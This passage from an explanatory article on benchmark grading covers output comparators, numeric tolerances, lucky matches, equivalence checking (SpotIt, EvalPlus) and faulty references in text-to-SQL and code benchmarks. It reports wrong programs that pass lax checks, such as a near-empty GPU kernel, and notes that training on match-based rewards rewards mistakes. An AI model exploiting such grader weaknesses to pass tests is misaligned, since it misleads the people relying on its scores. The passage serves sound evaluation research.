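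The mistakes that a set comparison misses are mainly in queries that ask for a list. If the owner instead asks only for the two largest orders, a program that sorts the wrong way returns 20 and 50 instead of 50 and 50, and a set comparison rejects it. Repeated rows also change the result when the program counts them, which is how the missing `DISTINCT` in BIRD's references affected scores.

Gao and colleagues use a stricter rule for UniQL. They compare ordered lists when the SQL sorts its rows with `ORDER BY`, and multisets otherwise. This catches both mistakes in the table, but it can also reject correct programs. If two customers tie, the database may return them in either order. If the person who wrote the reference sorted the rows out of habit, an unsorted candidate can fail even though the user never asked for an order. And if the owner asks which customers have ordered and the reference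 lists Ana twice, a multiset comparison rejects a list that names her once. Comparing sets avoids rejecting correct programs because of careless references like these, which is an advantage on a benchmark with as many flawed references as BIRD.

BIRD-style scoring also depends on the order and number of columns, because it treats each row as a tuple, a sequence of values in a fixed order. "Ana, 2" therefore differs from "2, Ana", and one extra column makes every row differ. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists column order, column names and small formatting differences among the common causes of false rejections. Column names matter only if the comparator reads them, and tuples don't include them.

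A comparator could allow extra columns by accepting any output that includes the reference's columns. This would pass a program that returns each customer's name along with a harmless customer number, but it would also pass one that returns several possible answers. If Ben ordered twice in 2025, a program could return both the number of orders, 4, and the number of customers, 3, and the owner would still have to work out which number was the answer.

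### Numeric tolerance

Computers round decimal numbers, so two correct programs can return slightly different results. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the last few digits. Comparators therefore usually treat two numbers *a* and *b* as equal if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol · |*b*|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of *b*, which is usually the reference value. If both are 0.01, the comparator allows a difference of 5.01 when the reference value is 500, and 0.015 when it is 0.5.

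An absolute tolerance only works if it is small compared with the correct answers. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that this is not the case in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors). KernelBench compares each kernel's output with that of a reference written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. For 16-bit numbers, it sets both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01.

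One of its problems asks for the softmax of every row in a table with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average entry in a correct output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. For a program that returns zero everywhere, the test on such an entry is

|0 − 0.0000025| = 0.0000025 ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.0000025 ≈ 0.01

The array of zeros passes because the tolerance is about 4,000 times the size of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros pass on 4 of the 60 problems they examined. On two of these, including softmax, zeros would pass even with the tolerance of 0.0001 that KernelBench uses for 32-bit numbers.

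Because of this flaw, one model-written kernel passed even though it applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows. Each row added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual entries were only about 0.001, which was small enough to pass. The kernel was 1.74 times as fast as the baseline, and the team considered it their best result for two days. Another kernel filled in just 0.3% of its output and passed with a speedup of 283 times, which was physically impossible and led the team to investigate. The 32-bit tolerance would have caught the kernel that worked in blocks, but not an array of zeros.

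A purely relative tolerance fixes the softmax problem. With atol at 0 and rtol at 0.01, the allowed difference for an average entry is 0.000000025, and an output of zeros fails because it is off by 100%. However, this rule can reject correct outputs when the reference value is zero or very close to it. If the reference value is exactly 0, the allowed difference is also 0, so a candidate with a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁷ fails.

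Agarwal and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in their own checks. They calculated relative error by dividing by the size of the correct value, with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹². Three correct convolutions, an operation common in image processing, then appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹ because the checks had divided ordinary rounding errors by such a small number.

They now compare the error with the scale of the whole output. If *y* is the reference array and *ŷ* is the candidate's, the candidate must satisfy both

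‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ < 0.02 and max|*ŷ* − *y*| / max|*y*| < 0.05

where ‖*y*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An array of zeros scores 1 on both measures and fails. A few correct values near zero do no harm, because the divisor depends on the whole array. The weakness of this rule is that large entries can hide errors in small ones. If the correct output is 1,000 and 1, a candidate that returns 1,000 and 5 has an error of only 0.4% on both measures, although its second number is five times too large.

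It helps to add checks that suit the operation. For example, Agarwal and colleagues check that each softmax row adds up to 1. Two kernels fail this check: one that worked in blocks, whose rows add up to 384, and one whose output is mostly empty, with rows that add up to 0.0026.

Changing the test data can also solve the problem. In the first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, the largest correct value in one problem was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01. They rescaled the data so that the largest correct value in every problem was at least 39 times the tolerance. Testing a comparator on an array of zeros before using it is an easy way to find such cases.

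### Comparators for nested outputs

Many programs return more than a number or a table. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *FEM-Bench*, test whether models can write code for the finite element method, which engineers use to predict how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. A function in this benchmark might return a single number, a matrix, or a dictionary that contains several lists. The comparator handles all of these with one recursive procedure:

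1. If the two outputs are numbers or arrays, it compares them within a set tolerance.
2. If they are lists or tuples, it takes them item by item and applies the whole procedure to each pair.
3. If they are dictionaries, it does the same for the values stored under each key.
4. At the first mismatch, however deep in the structure, it stops and returns "false".

A candidate passes only if its output matches the reference's on every chosen input. One task, computing the stiffness of a beam, has four sets of inputs.

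This comparator is strict about form, but the prompt specifies that form. It gives the function's name, its arguments and a description of the result. For the beam, the result is a 12-by-12 matrix, and the description lists the order of its rows and columns. A program that orders them differently doesn't follow the instructions, so it is fair to reject it.

FEM-Bench's task template also has a setting called `allow_negation_for_match`, which, judging by its name, lets a result match when all its signs are reversed. Some engineering tasks need this exception. For example, a column can buckle to the left or to the right, so two correct calculations of its buckled shape can have opposite signs.

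GraphGym compares outputs using a separate script for each task, written by a language model. The rules depend on the type of output. For instance, sets match in any order, and decimals match within a small tolerance. The scripts give one score for exact matches and another for partial credit, but the partial-credit formulas give different results for similar mistakes.

| Type | Partial credit | Reference | Candidate | Credit |
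|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Positions that agree, divided by the length of the longer list | [A, B, C, D] | [B, C, D] | 0 |
| Set | Shared items, divided by all items in either set | {A, B, C, D} | {B, C, D} | 0.75 |
| Dictionary | Keys with the right value, divided by the size of the larger dictionary | {A: 1, B: 2} | {A: 1, B: 3} | 0.5 |

An output that leaves out the first stop of a four-stop route gets no credit if it is graded as a list, because every later stop is in the wrong position. It would get three quarters of the credit if it were graded as a set.

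Partial credit changed scores little because few programs were nearly right as measured by these formulas. When the code read its graph from a file, the average score across 15 models was 63.1% for exact matches and 63.9% with partial credit.

For a few models, the partial-credit score is slightly lower than the exact-match score, such as 53.1% against 53.4%. This should be impossible, because an exact match should earn full credit. Some of the scripts probably define equality differently for the two scores, which is easy to miss when each task has its own comparator. Checking that the reference output gets full marks on both scores when graded as a candidate's output would catch many such faults.

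### Correct answers in the wrong form

Systems that haven't been adapted to a benchmark are often marked wrong for differences like listing the three customers instead of counting them. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an application that answers BIRD's questions in its own style. Under the rule that results must be identical, 54.2% of its answers were marked correct. The rule rejected some right answers because they gave names where the reference had ID numbers, 0.83 where the reference had 83%, or both values when the question was which was larger.

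The study also had GPT-5.4 grade the answers, given the query, the reference and both results. It judged 1,105 of 1,515 answers correct (73%), excluding unclear answers and ambiguous queries. Differences in form do not explain the whole gap between 54% and 73%, because GPT-5.4 also judged 161 of the references wrong, its verdicts can be mistaken, and the two percentages have different denominators.

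A program can also fail before it produces any output, because its function has the wrong name. The tests in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, call the model's function by a fixed name. If a test calls `count_customers` and the model has named its function `customer_count`, the test stops with an error, however good the code is. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, prompts that did not mention the expected names. The model solved 32 of the 257 tasks in at least one of 128 attempts, a pass@128 of 12.45%. In a separate run with the names in the prompts, it solved 204 tasks (79.38%).

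The model wrote new answers for the second run, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but random variation between runs cannot plausibly explain a jump from 32 tasks passed to 204. Fetanat's combined results also imply that the same model passed about 94% of the tasks in HumanEval, a similar benchmark whose prompts include the function's name. The 12.45% score therefore mainly reflects how often the model guessed the right name, rather than how well it could write Python.

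Whether an output is a list or a tuple can also affect its grade. Fetanat scored the same answers with two test runners. One treated a Python list and a tuple with the same contents as equal, and the other did not. This difference changed only a few verdicts, but a user who wanted two numbers would rarely care whether they came in a list or a tuple.

### Choosing how strict to be

If a loose rule accepts everything that a strict rule accepts and more, switching from the strict rule to the loose one can only remove false rejections and add false acceptances. To count both, researchers can run the two rules and have people read the outputs that only the loose rule accepts.

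Making a strict comparison rule more precise often works better than loosening it. In the shop example, a comparator that extracts the number from the output and checks whether it equals 3 will accept "3 customers" and reject "13".

Which kind of error is worse depends on the use. Zeng and colleagues argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw, while academic benchmarks tend to use execution accuracy because it is objective and easy to reproduce. Those are good reasons for benchmarks to use fixed rules, but weaker reasons to be strict about form, since a loose rule written in code is just as reproducible. Strictness about form also favours models that have learned the benchmark's conventions, as GraphWiz's advantage with answer tags shows.

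Stating the output format in the query makes it easier to choose how strictly to compare outputs. If the query is "How many customers ordered in 2025? Return one whole number", a program that returns a list of names violates the instruction and should fail. A strict rule then rejects few correct programs.

The instruction about what to return has to be specific, though. UniQL's prompt instructs models to return only the information requested in the query. One UniQL query is to rank schools by their writing scores, "showing their charter numbers". The reference program returns the charter numbers, the scores and a column of rank numbers. A program that returned only the charter numbers, ordered from highest score to lowest, would arguably follow the query exactly, but it would fail.

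A specific format can also reveal part of the answer. "Return one whole number" indicates that the model should count the customers instead of listing them, and a required function name such as `count_distinct_customers` indicates that it should count each customer once. The score then measures how well the model follows a detailed specification. A shop owner who types only "How many customers ordered in 2025?" might still get a list of names.

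## When the outputs match but the programs differ

Even a well-designed comparator can accept a wrong program, because it compares only what the two programs return on the test data. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes two cases from a test of text-to-SQL systems. In one, a generated query left out a `DISTINCT` that the task required, but it passed because the database had no duplicate values. In the other, a query combined two lists with `UNION DISTINCT`, which drops repeated rows, although the task called for `UNION ALL`, which keeps them. The grader accepted the query because its results matched the reference query's results on that database.

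### Agreement on one table and on every table

Two programs that match on the test data may not be semantically equivalent, because equivalence requires the same output on every permitted input. For database queries, *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) defines the permitted inputs as all possible databases, so even agreement on a thousand of them doesn't prove equivalence.

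This definition of equivalence depends on which outputs count as equal and which database contents are permitted. Under BIRD's rule of comparing results as sets, a program that drops repeated rows from a list is equivalent to one that keeps them. If the shop in the running example sold yearly memberships and its database blocked a second purchase in the same year, the program that counts rows would be equivalent to the reference. In an ordinary shop, two more orders are enough to show that the programs are not equivalent.

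| Customer | Year |
|---|---|
| Ana | 2025 |
| Ben | 2025 |
| Cho | 2025 |
| Ana | 2024 |
| Ana (new row) | 2025 |
| Dev (new row) | 2024 |

The right answer is still 3, since only Ana, Ben and Cho ordered in 2025. The next table shows what each program returns on the original four rows, on these six, and after a 2025 order from a new customer, Eli, brings the total to seven. It also includes a new candidate, the open-ended counter, which has `year >= 2025` where the reference has `year = 2025`.

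| Program | Four rows | Six rows | Seven rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Row counter | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All-years counter | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open-ended counter | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The row counter and the all-years counter stop matching the reference when the two new rows are added, and Fixed 3 stops matching when Eli's order is added. The open-ended counter matches the reference on all three tables and will continue to match until the data includes an order from 2026.

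These rows are easy to pick when the mistakes are already known. But benchmark builders have to prepare the data before any model has answered, so they need a way to guess the mistakes.

### Test databases built around the reference

Zhong and colleagues guessed the mistakes by making one small change at a time to the reference. They changed a number, a piece of text, a comparison sign or a column name, or deleted a whole clause, and called the results neighbour queries. For the shop's reference, the neighbours would include one with `year >= 2025`, one without `DISTINCT` and one without the condition on the year. The first is the open-ended counter, and the other two make the same mistakes as the row counter and the all-years counter.

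They then generated random databases with the right tables and columns, and planted values from the reference and values close to them. For a condition such as `AGE >= 34`, the data might include people aged 33, 34 and 35. They kept a database only if it distinguished the reference from a neighbour that none of the databases already kept could distinguish from it. They call this collection a distilled test suite, and a candidate passes only if it matches the reference on every database.

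The 1,034 reference queries in Spider's development set had an average of 94 neighbours each. The team tried 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept an average of 42 per query. Running all the references on the kept databases took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with about one minute on Spider's own databases. Spider's own databases failed to separate 5% of the neighbours from their references. The random databases reduced this to under 1%, and most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to their references.

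Zhong and colleagues used the suite to make an early measurement of how often lucky matches happen. They ran it on the answers of 21 now outdated systems from Spider's leaderboard, all from 2020 or earlier. Comparing outputs on Spider's own databases had wrongly accepted 6.5% of all queries on average, and 9.0% for the worst system. The average rose from 3.6% on easy queries to 11.0% on the hardest. Because these are percentages of all queries, a 6.5% rate for a system with 65% of its answers accepted would mean that one acceptance in ten was luck.

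The systems ranked almost the same under both ways of scoring, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over all queries, though only 0.82 on the hardest. Lucky matches had therefore raised most systems' scores by similar amounts. This matters less for a leaderboard than for somebody deciding whether a system is good enough to use.

The team also found that a single random database from the same generator would have given the same verdicts as the full suite on all 21 systems. This suggests that the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. A few rows on either side of every boundary can be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones. The team still recommends the full suite, because no single database separates all the neighbours.

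Random data miss some differences. One Spider query is about dogs younger than the average age. To separate `<` from `<=`, a database needs a dog whose age is exactly the average, and none of the 1,000 random databases had one. The suite also covers only the parts of the reference, so it can miss conditions that a candidate adds. If a candidate for the shop's query added `customer <> 'Zed'`, nothing in the reference would prompt anyone to include a customer called Zed in the test data. Zhong and colleagues never saw a model make a mistake this odd, but they warned that this could change once researchers started optimizing for their score.

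Generated data can also cause false rejections. Suppose a database of basketball games has one column for whether team A won and two for the scores. A program can find team A's wins from the win column or from the scores. But a random generator that doesn't enforce the rules of basketball may create an impossible game that team A won with the lower score. If the reference uses the win column, a correct program that compares the scores will then fail. To restrict tests to permitted inputs, Zhong and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers specify how to generate valid databases.

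### EvalPlus and the extra tests for HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for Python by adding tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Its tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.

EvalPlus gave ChatGPT the reference program and some existing test inputs, and asked for inputs that would be hard to handle. This produced about 30 inputs per task, which the tool then altered according to their type, for example by changing a whole number by 1 or by removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list. For 83 tasks, the team wrote explicit conditions on valid inputs, such as "n must be positive", so that no program would fail on an input it was never meant to handle. A candidate passed if it returned the same output as the reference on every input.

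One task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then, in its last line, turned the list into a set, which doesn't preserve order. The numbers happened to come out in order with HumanEval's own test inputs, such as [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], but not with [6, 8, 1] for both lists.

The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved with one attempt per task. The last two columns, calculated from those scores, show how common lucky passes were, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

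| Model | Original tests | Larger set | Lucky passes among accepted programs | Lucky passes among programs that fail the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 13% | 27% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 6% | 13% |
| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 | 14% | 7% |

The models are obsolete, but the last column is still a useful warning. About half of GPT-4's wrong programs had passed the original tests, compared with one in 14 of StarCoder's. Weak models tend to make gross mistakes that almost any test catches, while a strong model's remaining mistakes more often show up only on unusual inputs. As models improve, a larger share of their wrong programs can therefore pass the same tests. However, the share of accepted programs that were wrong was about the same for GPT-4, ChatGPT and StarCoder.

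The larger set also changed the order. Phind-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on the original tests and ahead of it on the new ones.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with 16 selected tests per task, close to its 76.2% on the full set. Of the three ways to choose tests, the best was to keep those that other models' wrong programs had failed, which gave 78.7% with 14 tests. Choosing tests that together ran every branch of the reference program gave 86.0%, hardly lower than the original score. Choosing tests that caught small artificial errors planted in the reference, the same idea as the neighbour queries, gave 82.9%.

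EvalPlus depends on the reference programs more than HumanEval did, because it runs them to get the expected output for each new input. EvalPlus therefore wrote its own solutions and compared them with HumanEval's. It found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

One of the ten programs, meant to check whether a date is valid, contains the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the program rejects any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December 1999. Putting brackets around the two `day` comparisons would fix it. None of HumanEval's tests for the task exposed the error, so correct programs and programs with the same mistake had both passed.

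### Searching for a database on which two queries differ

Extra test data find differences between queries by trial and error. A more systematic approach is to have a computer determine whether any database exists on which two queries give different results. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, SpotIt, that does this for text-to-SQL.

Two different queries can return the same rows from a test table. For example, one query might select the rows with `id > 1` and another those with `id > 2`. If the table contains the ids 1, 3 and 4, both queries return 3 and 4, so a comparator that checks only the output accepts either in place of the other.

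SpotIt starts with a table of one row and leaves the id as an unknown, *x*. The first query returns the row if *x* > 1, and the second returns it if *x* > 2. The results differ if exactly one of these conditions holds:

(*x* > 1 and *x* ≤ 2) or (*x* ≤ 1 and *x* > 2)

The second bracket can't be satisfied. The only whole number that satisfies the first is *x* = 2, so a table whose single row has the id 2 separates the two queries. A program called an SMT solver finds such values by logical deduction, without trying them one by one. If no solution exists with one row, SpotIt tries two rows per table, then three, up to a limit of five. When it finds a solution, it builds that database in a real database system and runs both queries on it, because its translation of SQL into logic isn't perfect. Between 93% and 96% of the databases it found passed this check.

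The limit on the number of rows is necessary because full equivalence of SQL queries is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every pair of queries. A table can record a program's run, one step per row, and a query can check that each step follows from the one before. A query can therefore be written to return a row exactly when the table records a complete run of a given program. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything if and only if the program runs forever. A procedure that decided equivalence would therefore also decide which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

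Small databases are usually enough in practice. In the shop, one row separates the all-years counter from the reference. With only Dev's 2024 order in the table, the counter returns 1 and the reference returns 0. Separating the row counter takes two rows, both for Ana in 2025. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the row limit, they found many more differences with two rows than with one, and few new ones beyond three. A limit of five misses some differences, such as the one between "customers with more than five orders" and "customers with more than six", because a five-row table can't hold more than five orders.

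The team used SpotIt to check every answer from ten systems that BIRD's own comparison had accepted on its development queries. When a database made one system's query return a different result from the reference query, the team tried the same database on the other nine systems' queries. Results for five of the systems are below.

| System | Accuracy on BIRD's databases | Accuracy with SpotIt | Drop in points | Share of acceptances lost |
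|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32% (1st) | 57.82% (4th) | 13.5 | 19% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2nd) | 59.13% (1st) | 11.4 | 16% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3rd) | 55.02% (6th) | 14.3 | 21% |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4th) | 59.00% (2nd) | 10.2 | 15% |
| CHESS | 63.62% (9th) | 52.35% (9th) | 11.3 | 18% |

Klopfenstein and colleagues' introduction gives the drop as 11.3% to 14.2%, meaning percentage points. Their detailed results for the ten systems show a slightly wider range of 10.2 to 14.3 points. Each system loses 15% to 21% of its accepted answers.

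SpotIt probably missed some differences. An answer stays accepted if SpotIt reaches the row limit, runs out of time or can't translate the SQL. On BIRD, it could translate 94% to 97% of the accepted pairs. On 135 queries from the harder Spider 2.0, it could translate only 51% for GPT-5 and 61% for a system called OmniSQL. Even so, it found differences in 8 of GPT-5's 57 accepted answers and 16 of OmniSQL's 46.

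### When the reference is the wrong one

A difference between two queries does not show which is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 accepted CSC-SQL answers that SpotIt had found to differ from the reference. The candidate was wrong in 13 cases. For example, one question was about the college of the person named Katy with a particular major, but the candidate searched only for the name. In five cases the question was ambiguous. One hospital question, for instance, could have meant either patients or visits. In most of the other cases, the reference was wrong.

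One of the faulty references is for the query "Which is the youngest patient with an abnormal anti-ribonuclear protein level?", which also asks for the date of birth. The laboratory table uses the codes `-` and `+-` for levels that are not abnormal, so the program has to exclude both. The reference uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but the database treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the reference excludes only `-`. CSC-SQL's query excludes both codes.

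On BIRD's database, both queries return 28 August 1989. SpotIt found a database with one patient, born on 1 January 1000, whose only test result is `+-`. The reference returns that patient's birthday, but the candidate correctly returns nothing. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference.

SpotIt found differences between about 207 accepted answers and their references, which lowered CSC-SQL's measured accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. If the sample of 50 is typical, the candidate was wrong in about 54 of these cases, which accounts for 3.5 points of the drop. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 points. In many of the remaining cases, a correct program had matched a faulty reference's output by luck, and the stricter comparison wrongly rejected it.

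The rankings have the same weakness. CHESS came first when Jin and colleagues corrected the references on their sample of BIRD, but it stays ninth out of ten under SpotIt, which compares its output with the uncorrected references. Because annotation errors are so common in BIRD, a stricter comparison makes sense only after the references are corrected.

SpotIt may therefore be more useful for finding wrong references than for scoring. On 36 queries, all ten systems matched the reference on BIRD's database but differed from it on some other database. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the query was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

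The databases that SpotIt finds are also small enough for a person to check by eye. A shop owner who can't read SQL could still answer "If Ana is your only customer and she orders twice, should the count be 1 or 2?" The answer would show which program to trust without assuming that the reference was right.

### Reading the program: the PowerCodeBench audit

Equivalence checkers work for SQL because SQL is a fairly small language. No such tool covers a Python program that calls a large engineering library, so a person or a language model has to examine what the program does. Some systems use a language model. In *ROSE* (2026), for example, a model compares the logic of the two queries even when their results match. The most detailed recent audit relied on engineers.

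*Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) introduced PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 requests for calculations on electricity grids. A typical request is to change a transformer's settings, disconnect line 54 of a model of the Illinois grid, calculate the power flow and report the lowest voltage. The LLM writes a program with pandapower, a Python library for simulating grids. The program passes if it prints the same number as the reference program, to within about 1% for decimal numbers.

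A wrong program can easily pass such a test. The answer to the Illinois request is 0.9861, on a scale where 1 is the grid's nominal voltage, so any number from about 0.976 to 0.996 passes. Voltages in a working grid are normally close to 1, so a program that doesn't disconnect the line could well return a number in that range.

To find out how often this happens, Wu and colleagues sampled 610 passing outputs. Of these, 460 came from the team's full method, 400 with open-weight models and 60 with four commercial models. This method gives the model selected pages of the library's documentation and up to three rounds of guided repair. The other 150 came from a baseline that gave the model only its error messages between attempts. The team separately sampled 170 matched pairs, in which the same model had passed the same task with both methods.

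They re-ran the programs and recorded what each one did. Five automatic checks covered

- whether the program used the right grid and made the requested changes
- whether it ran the right kind of calculation, and whether the calculation reached a solution
- whether the results were physically plausible, for instance whether the power generated matched the power used and lost
- whether it read the answer from the right place in the results
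- whether the printed number came from the simulation at all.

For the last check, they altered the grid and looked at whether the number changed. A program like Fixed 3 would fail it.

The checks flagged 332 of the 610 outputs. Two practising power engineers judged each one independently and agreed on 313. The team also reviewed the 278 unflagged outputs and found another 14 wrong analyses. It left out 38 outputs because the request was unclear or had more than one valid answer.

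One request specified a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that engineers use for speed. The model wrote `runpp(method='dc')`, but pandapower ignores that setting and runs the full AC calculation. The correct command is `rundcpp`. Reading the code alone would not have been enough to catch the mistake, because the call looks right. The output can also pass, because the two calculations can give similar numbers. The team caught the mistake because they had recorded which calculation the library ran.

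In the 170 pairs, the full method's program performed the requested analysis in 149 cases (87.6%) and the baseline's in 112 (65.9%), a difference of 21.8 percentage points (95% interval 14.7 to 28.8). This is a little surprising because the full method also gave the model feedback when its number was wrong, without revealing the right one. Extra attempts after that feedback could have produced more matches by chance. The documentation seems to have outweighed any such effect.

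The pairs contain only tasks that both methods passed, so they don't show how reliable a typical accepted output is. To estimate that, Wu and colleagues weighted the 400 outputs to represent everything the comparator had accepted from open-weight models with the full method. They estimate that 81.5% of these accepted outputs came from the requested analysis, with an interval from about 78% to 85%. The estimate was 55% for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and 85% for the strongest open-weight models. If a setup with the average rate scored 60%, it would have run the requested analysis on roughly 49% of the tasks.

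The engineers' standard was stricter than semantic equivalence in one way. Under their rules, different code for the same calculation passed, but a program that omitted a change generally failed, even if the change had no effect on the number requested. Some of the 18.5% may therefore be programs that would also give the right answer on other grids.

A tighter tolerance would have caught many of the wrong analyses, though not most of them. When Wu and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 1% to 0.1%, the comparison rejected 40% of the false acceptances in the main sample and only 1.7% of the faithful outputs. The estimated share of wrong analyses among accepted outputs fell from 18.5% to 12.0%. Few faithful outputs were rejected because the reference and a faithful program use the same library to run the same simulation, so their numbers are nearly identical. There was therefore little reason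 to allow a 1% difference.

The automatic checks could not have replaced the engineers. They caught 90% of the wrong analyses, but only 43% of their flags were correct, not counting the outputs the team left out.

### When a lucky match is good enough

An output that matches by luck is good enough for a user who needs one number, once. The row counter's answer of 3 was good enough for the shop's owner. It also doesn't matter to a hospital how its query would handle a patient born in the year 1000.

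The usual reply is that a benchmark score is meant to predict how a system will do on new queries, and luck won't carry over. But some of it will. Programs can be lucky on new queries too, and the user gets a right answer each time. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct on all data, and λ the share of the others that return the right answer anyway. If the references are right, the expected score is

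*p* + (1 − *p*) · λ

With *p* = 60% and λ = 25%, the score is 70%. If λ is also 25% on the user's own data, the user will get right answers 70% of the time, matching the score. Counting only the correct programs would give 60%, which underestimates how often the user gets right answers.

The reply does hold when the user's data expose more errors than the test data. A benchmark with few repeat customers, or only one person called Katy, has a high λ. If λ falls to 5% on a real company's tables, the user gets right answers only 62% of the time, which they could not have predicted from the 70% score. The best protection is to use test data that resemble the user's own, with realistic duplicates, blanks and borderline values. This also avoids rejecting programs because of how they handle basketball games that could not happen.

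It also holds when people keep the program. A query behind a sales report runs on new data every month, and the row counter will be wrong the first month somebody orders twice. An engineer who reuses a grid simulation to test other loads faces the same risk. For these users, the 60% is the relevant figure.

Lucky matches do the most harm when the comparison is used to train a model, because training then rewards mistakes. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards based on matching results had an average false-positive rate of 32.8%, which in the usual sense of the term means that about a third of the wrong queries earned the reward. The researchers added an equivalence check to the reward, along with a separate incentive to use the notes supplied with each query. Their earlier training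 method had left the model 3 to 4 points below human accuracy on corrected versions of BIRD, and the new one closed the gap. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from no longer rewarding lucky matches.

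## When one fixed answer key is not enough

A benchmark's answer key is its stored reference programs or outputs, which the comparator treats as the only right answers. Even a key without mistakes can cause false rejections, because the query may have more than one reasonable reading, one reading may have several correct outputs, or the right answer may change after it is stored.

### Queries with more than one reasonable reading

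One hospital query in BIRD is for the number of male patients who had tests between 1995 and 1997, were later diagnosed with Behçet disease (an inflammation of the blood vessels) and were not admitted for treatment. The reference program joins the patients to their examinations and counts the rows, so a man with two matching examinations counts twice. A model's program uses `COUNT(DISTINCT patient.id)` and counts him once.

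On BIRD's database both programs return 2, because each of the two men has only one matching examination. SpotIt found a database with a repeat examination, where the program that counts examinations returns 2 and the one that counts patients returns 1. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both programs defensible. A hospital might count examinations to measure its workload, or patients to learn how many people were involved.

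The case for counting examinations is fairly weak, since the query says "patients", and Jin and colleagues treated a missing `DISTINCT` in similar BIRD counts as a plain mistake in the reference. Both programs also leave out another possible reading of the query. They look for a single examination that took place in 1995–97 and recorded Behçet disease, so they don't count a man who had a test in 1996 and was diagnosed in 1998, even though he fits the wording at least as well.

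Estimates of how common ambiguity is depend on how plausible a second reading must be. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) calls a query ambiguous when several interpretations are equally likely, which might exclude the hospital query. Jin and colleagues required only that several readings be reasonable and give different results, and also counted unclear output formats. They found ambiguity in about 16% of BIRD items and 15% of Spider 2.0 items. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, an analysis of Spider 2.0 by the company Emergence AI, counts every choice that could change the result and finds 10 to 12 in an average query. One query, about the number of days between a website visitor's first visit and first transaction, has 11, including which time zone to use and what counts as a visit.

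The most direct remedy is to rewrite the query. One BIRD query, about which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, was unclear about the year and about whether to return the driver's name or ID number. Jin and colleagues changed it to cover every year of the race and to request the ID.

This works for two open choices, but not for 11. Even with only two options each, 11 choices allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, though many would give the same result. A good assistant might also respond to the original query by asking which year the user meant, and a benchmark with rewritten queries can't test for that. Hou and colleagues recommend labelling ambiguous queries, which would let researchers keep the original wording and report those queries separately.

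### Ties for first place

A query can have one clear reading and still have several correct outputs. Suppose the shop's owner wants to send a gift to whoever ordered most often in 2025 and asks for one name. In the original four-row table, Ana, Ben and Cho each ordered once that year, so any of the three is correct. The reference program is

`SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2025 GROUP BY customer ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1`

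`LIMIT 1` keeps only the first row, and SQL does not specify which of the tied customers comes first. If the database puts Ana first, the comparator rejects a correct program that returns Ben. If the owner had asked only "Who ordered most often in 2025?", a program that listed all three names would arguably also be correct.

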